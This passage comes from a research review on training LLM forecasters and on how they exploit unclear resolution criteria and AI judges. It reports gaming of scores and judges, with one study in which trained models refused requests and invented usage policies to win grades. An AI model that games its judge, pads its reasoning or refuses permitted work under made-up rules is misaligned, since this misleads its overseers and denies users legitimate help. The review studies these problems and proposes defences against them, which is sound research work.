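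Discarding unresolved questions can also bias forecasts in the same way as annulling them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks models about the next day's events and looks up the answers the following evening. The system first removes questions that a language model judges impossible to resolve objectively. Over five days, it still found no answer for an average of 36% of the questions, often because a source had not yet published it, and dropped those questions from training.

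Suppose each question in a set has a 0.3 chance of resolving yes, and the system finds the answer for 80% of those that resolve yes but only 58% of those that resolve no. It would discard about 35% of the questions, and a forecast of 0.37 would have the best expected score on the rest. Han and colleagues don't report whether yes and no answers were missing at different rates, but a system could measure this by keeping its discarded questions and looking them up again a week later.

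#### Does calibration transfer?

Calibration doesn't always carry over from one set of clear questions to another. Training reduced the calibration error of the Qwen model in *Future-as-Label* from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 human-written Metaculus questions. That is still higher than its error of 0.060 on questions made by its own pipeline, although chance alone could add about 0.06 in a sample this small. In question answering, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had a calibration error of 0.09 on the type of question it was trained on. Its error on other datasets averaged 0.20, down from 0.48 before training.

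Corrections applied after a model has answered can fail in the same way. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) fitted several corrections on data from one source and tested them on 3,208 questions from another, Kalshi. The traditional corrections made calibration worse, but the paper's own method, a small model trained to adjust the forecasts, still worked. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration on unfamiliar kinds of data among the problems that still need work.

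The FutureWorld study comes closest to testing transfer to overlapping answers. Han and colleagues trained three small models on yes-or-no questions, then tested them on a benchmark that includes lists with several correct answers. In one example, the models must predict which of 22 words or phrases Google will mention on an earnings call. All three models' overall scores improved over five days of testing.

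But the models only had to select answers, not give probabilities. The benchmark scores a selection by doubling the number of correct picks and dividing by the number of picks plus the number of correct answers. A model that picks three phrases, two of them among the four that Google mentions, scores 4/7, or 0.57. It gets the same score whether it was 55% or 99% sure of each pick, so the score doesn't measure calibration. The overall score also averages these list questions with yes-or-no and numerical ones, which may account for much of the improvement. *OracleProto* (2026), another benchmark that allows several correct answers, also requires a set of answers without probabilities.

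A direct test would be to ask a model trained on clear questions for a separate probability for each answer in an overlapping list, then compare those probabilities with how often the answers come true. Prophet Arena already collects forecasts in this form, so a developer could run a model there before and after training and report the calibration error for overlapping lists separately. Questions with vague criteria are harder to test because somebody first has to decide how each one resolved. A developer could start with the questions that Turtel and colleagues' resolver rejects, have several people resolve each one independently, and record how often they disagree.

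## How can a model gain from unclear criteria, and what prevents it?

When a developer adds unclear questions to training, the model can learn how the resolver treats vague words, missing sources and borderline cases, as well as learning about the events themselves. A higher score gained this way is exploitation if the forecasts give no better information about what the question's writer meant to ask.

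A forecaster can report its true belief about the verdict and still exploit unclear criteria, because exploitation depends on where a gain in score came from. The forecaster can improve its score by learning more about the events, which is what the organiser wants, or by learning only the resolver's habits. The second gain is exploitation unless the forecast's reader wanted to know about the verdict itself, as a trader does.

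### A better score from a worse forecast

Suppose a benchmark asks about obscure administrative matters, such as additions to a sanctions list. The evidence supports a 0.8 chance of yes on half the questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half. The resolver searches the web and records no when it finds nothing, so it misses half of the true yeses but never records a false one. The chance of a recorded yes is therefore 0.4 on the first set of questions and 0.1 on the second.

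| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score against the record | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the event | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicts the verdict | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.245 |
| Ignores the evidence | 0.25 throughout | 0.19 | 0.31 |

A model that moves from the first row to the second improves its score by 0.085, and its forecasts of the events get worse by the same amount. Both changes equal the average squared distance between the two sets of forecasts. A reader who knows the resolver's habit can recover 0.8 and 0.2 by doubling the second row's forecasts. Nobody can recover them from the third forecaster, which uses only the fact that the resolver records yes a quarter of the time, yet it still scores better than the forecaster that judged every event correctly.

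A resolver this bad should be rare. If a resolver missed 10% of true yeses, a model that learned to expect those errors would improve its score by only 0.003, and a model that ignored the evidence would score worse. Bosse and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found one wrongly resolved as no, though they don't give a separate rate for obscure questions.

It is hard to tell from scores whether a model has learned to predict events or the resolver's mistakes. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve no. They attribute this to institutions being slow, and a model that learns this pattern has learned something true. But the same low forecasts would also score well if the resolver failed to find an announcement. When Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules,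 training moved many forecasts towards low probabilities. This was probably mostly a sound correction, since only 27% of the training questions resolved yes and untrained models tend to lean towards yes. The test scores can't confirm that, because the same procedure resolved the training and test questions.

Even when errors in the recorded outcomes are random, a model scores better by hedging its most confident forecasts, which also adds no information about the events.

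### Clues in the wording

Machine-written questions can reveal their answers. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to a question generated from an article is often yes, and the question may be more specific than anything a person would have asked beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster asked this in October should say almost certainly not, unless they know the question was generated from an article, in which case they should say yes.

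To measure the problem, the same paper trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on several question sets. The model received no news articles and had no information about the outcomes it had to predict. On yes-or-no questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from news, its accuracy exceeded 80%, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. It also scored up to 80% on their four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Regenerating the four-option questions with a newer model and better prompts lowered this to 55%, still far above chance. DeBERTa scored 55% on questions that people had written for Metaculus and 59% on those written for Manifold.

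Choosing test questions after they have resolved can also give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question to test a model in 2025. If the model knows the test date, it can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not have resolved yes by then. In one published set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.

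A model can also learn to use such clues during training. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions their pipeline selected contained the answer in their text. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned shortcuts. They detected the decline because they tested on cleaner questions. If the test questions had leaked their answers in the same way, the model might have appeared to improve.

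Withholding the evidence and scoring the model's forecasts helps show how much it gains from a question's wording. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions and no other information. On the more recent half, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, which beat a constant forecast at the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033. That small lead includes what the models gained from real knowledge of the world, so they can't have gained much from the wording of these questions.

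The check is more informative when run both before and after training. Tested without articles, the forecaster built by Ye and colleagues improved from 0.801 before training to 0.765 after. An even split between the answers scores 0.771, so the trained model did about as well as a forecaster that knows nothing. It had probably become less overconfident rather than better at spotting clues.

### Choosing questions and betting on a scenario

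A model that may skip questions can improve its average score by skipping the difficult ones. If its honest forecasts are 0.95 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, its expected Brier score is 0.144. Answering only the first half cuts that to 0.048, although none of its forecasts has improved. Unclear questions are obvious ones to skip, because doubt about how the resolver will read them usually pulls the forecast towards 0.5.

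Models can learn to make such choices well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate component trained to decide which of a model's trivia answers to submit. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, it submitted more answers (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of those were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). This helps someone who wants reliable facts, but on a forecasting leaderboard the same skill would make a model look better than one that answered everything.

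Answers can also go missing by accident. When Li and colleagues tested several Claude models, one gave usable forecasts on 1,152 recent questions and the others on about 1,500. The researchers therefore compared each pair of models only on questions that both had answered. An organiser who wants a single ranking could instead score each missing answer as a forecast at the base rate.

A model that answers everything can still gain by betting on one scenario. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 facing many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over the possible winners of the presidential election, but one trying to top the leaderboard picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. It will score very well or very badly, and the risk of a very bad score doesn't matter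 if the only goal is to rank first.

The paper simplifies this to coin flips. A hidden fair coin sets the chance of heads for all the visible flips to either 2/3 or 1/3. One forecaster always gives heads a 2/3 chance, another always gives it 1/3, and the calibrated one gives it 1/2. The table shows their expected log scores per flip.

| Forecast for heads | If the flips favour heads | If the flips favour tails | Average |
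|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score but almost never comes first. With 100 flips, it comes first only if between 42 and 58 are heads, which happens about 4% of the time.

The log score is strictly proper on each of those flips, so honest forecasts give the best expected total. But topping a leaderboard requires the highest actual total, and when many answers depend on one hidden fact, a forecaster can raise the chance of getting it by accepting a worse expected total. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring the answers to "maximize my probability of winning".

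Unclear criteria create such hidden facts. If a resolver reads "suit" or "permanent" strictly on one question, it will probably do so on every question that uses the word. A model that always assumes the strict reading may rank above one that honestly weighs both readings.

It is unclear whether current models bet like this deliberately. Training on a proper score rewards a model's average score, not its rank. But if a developer tests fifty models with different biases and keeps the best, the winner will often be one whose bias happened to suit that year's events, even if no model bet deliberately. *Pitfalls* recommends testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single election or pandemic affects them all.

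Changing the prize is harder. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves that any contest with a single prize and no element of chance undermines the incentive to be honest. One of its remedies picks a winner for each question by a lottery that favours better forecasts, then gives the prize to whoever has won the most questions. This makes honesty strictly best only if information about one event doesn't help forecasters predict the others. That condition fails when one election or one reading settles dozens of questions. A lottery can also give the prize to a worse forecaster, so few benchmark designers are likely to want one.

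### Persuading the judge

A model can make all of these gains without any contact with the resolver. If the resolver reads the forecast or the reasoning behind it, the way the model writes can also sway the decision. The best experiments on this come from other tasks, such as medical advice and creative writing, in which a language model grades each answer and the grade becomes the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its grade without doing the task better.

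Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. The judge gave a bonus for one arbitrary feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and the researchers also recorded the grade without the bonus. They trained a small model on two tasks with four biases each. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to earn the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, and its reward kept rising while the grade without the bonus stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, the model that had learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the planted bias and 42.8 before any training.

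The model found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is a bad sign for forecasting, because "no" is usually the right answer to an obscure question. Training would therefore reinforce "no" forecasts from the start, both when the resolver correctly resolves a question to "no" and when it does so by mistake.

With a better judge, much less of the credit a model gains is undeserved. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using judges that checked answers against a fixed list of criteria, then had three stronger models recheck the results. Among the criteria that the training judge counted as newly satisfied, they measured the share that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed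 between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. Resolution criteria often have several parts, for example when a deal counts only if both sides sign it and publish the text.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether models will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that grade mathematics answers and sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". One judge had an accuracy of 0.979 and a related one 0.933, but on hard problems models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

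In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest product of how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick may be the only success in its group of attempts and so get a large boost under GRPO. However, the researchers had deliberately taught the models the tricks. Without this teaching, the small model they used almost never produced one, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

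Models can also learn to write answers that fool judges they weren't trained against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against judges that reason before grading, and a larger reference judge rated the results highly. The models earned these ratings by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declaring their refusal appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In GPT-4.1's comparisons of creative writing, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

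*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that learned which technical terms a judge of written rationales favoured and began every rationale with a fixed paragraph full of them. A judge that rewards forecasters for mentioning base rates or opposing evidence would encourage the same padding.

Scoring only the outcome avoids this, but then nothing keeps the reasoning useful. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better eventually stopped reasoning and wrote nine tokens per answer, while its reward stayed about the same. Because the score didn't rise and the predictions may have been as informative as before, this isn't exploitation in the sense used here, though the paper calls it reward hacking. It does remove one way to catch exploitation, because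 there is no reasoning to check.

### Writing or interpreting one's own criteria

A model that resolves its own questions can score well with little knowledge by reading unclear outcomes to match its forecasts. Suppose a question has a 0.2 chance of a clear yes, a 0.2 chance of a clear no, and a 0.6 chance of an outcome that depends on how one reads the criteria. The model reports 0.8 and later reads every unclear outcome as yes. Its expected Brier score is 0.16, and it looks perfectly calibrated because its forecasts of 0.8 come true 80% of the time. It would score the same by reporting 0.2 and reading every unclear outcome as no. If someone else settled the unclear cases by tossing a coin, the model's best forecast would be 0.5, with a worse expected score of 0.25.

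A model that writes its own questions gains a similar advantage, since it can ask things it is already sure of. The nearest evidence on self-judging comes from fiction writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification of their stories began inserting stray non-English tokens into them. This is weak evidence about forecasting, but it suggests that a model's own judgement is not a stable target for training.

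### What the defences stop, and what they cost

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver never sees the forecast | Persuasion | Learning the resolver's habits | In use, but no direct comparison |
| Different resolvers for training and testing | Tricks that fool one resolver | Weaknesses both share | Tested on judges of written answers |
| Test questions resolved by people | Errors specific to AI resolvers | Disputes that people can't settle either | Used on small samples |
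| Criteria fixed in advance | Rewriting the question afterwards | Loose reading of the criteria | Tested on judges of written answers |
| Paired questions with opposite answers | Clues in the wording | A biased resolver | Partly tested |
| Separate scores for clear and disputed questions | Gains hidden in an average | Errors on which all resolvers agree | Only proposed |
| Separate reports for event and verdict | Passing off one as the other | False event reports that nobody checks | Only proposed |

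Hiding the forecast from the resolver should be standard. Turtel and colleagues do it, and it has no downside when the question is about an event. The forecast can't be hidden when a judge has to grade its reasoning. An answer matcher has to see the answer but doesn't need to see the stated confidence.

Testing with a second resolver takes little extra work and catches many problems. The three checkers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the weak judge's mistakes, and Chandak and colleagues changed both the answer matcher and the news sources between training and testing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests watching the gap between the training judge's grades and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge can't make that gap grow, so growth is a warning. But the gap will stay small if the same trick fools both judges, as happened in the study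 by Liu and colleagues. AI resolvers can also share a weakness, so for forecasting, giving the second resolver different sources, such as the original database, probably matters more than using a different model.

People are the best check on AI resolvers, and they need to resolve fewer questions by hand when the resolver makes more errors. In the worked example with the sanctions list, about 33 questions would be enough for the honest forecaster's expected lead over the verdict forecaster to reach twice its standard error. At 13 minutes per question, as in the check for Bosse and colleagues, that would take seven hours. If the resolver missed only 10% of yeses, the same test would need about 760 questions and 164 hours.

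Testing the resolver takes less work than testing the forecaster. An organiser can give it obscure questions whose answer is known to be yes and count how often it resolves them as no. Lyu and colleagues' results support this kind of audit, because they could usually predict before training which trick would become dominant. They blocked one trick with a rule in four runs, and in three of those they had correctly predicted which trick would replace it. But the audit has to cover the kinds of question the model will face. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned to agree with people on 80% of a small sample agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

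Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the model from rewriting the question after the event, but a judge still has to apply them. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the criteria were fixed, but the weak judge gave more and more false credit. Even the strong judge didn't solve the problem, because the criteria rewarded complete answers and omitted other qualities. Gupta and Joshi note that judges who didn't see the criteria preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

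Paired questions guard against clues in the wording. Paleka and colleagues had a language model change key names in questions generated from news while keeping the theme, to offset the tendency towards yes. A forecaster that can't tell apart two questions with opposite answers will give both the same probability p. Its average Brier score on the pair is then (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, which is never below 0.25, so it can't gain from clues that both questions share. But the altered question may look odd in a way a classifier can detect. Dai and colleagues also added altered questions, and DeBERTa still passed 80%. Pairs also don't help against a resolver that defaults to no, since it may mark the altered question correctly without checking anything.

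Scoring clear and disputed questions separately would show where an improvement came from. If a model improves only on questions that independent resolvers dispute, it has probably learned how one resolver decides. The organiser has to sort the questions without looking at the forecasts, and the disputed group may be small. Bosse and colleagues' agents disagreed on 131 of 1,499 questions, too few to detect a modest gain. The sanctions question would also have been wrongly counted as clear if every agent had made the same mistake on it.

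Asking for the event and the verdict separately, as the section on verdicts proposed, would let a model report 0.8 for the sanctions and 0.4 for the resolver recording them, instead of choosing between the two. A proper score can reward the verdict forecast using the resolver's record. To score the event forecast, people must check at least a random sample of questions, and the model must not know which ones. Otherwise it could report any probability for the event without losing points. A developer could test this on a few hundred obscure questions by training one model to give a single forecast and another to give both, then resolving a random sample by hand to see whether the second model's event forecasts are more accurate.
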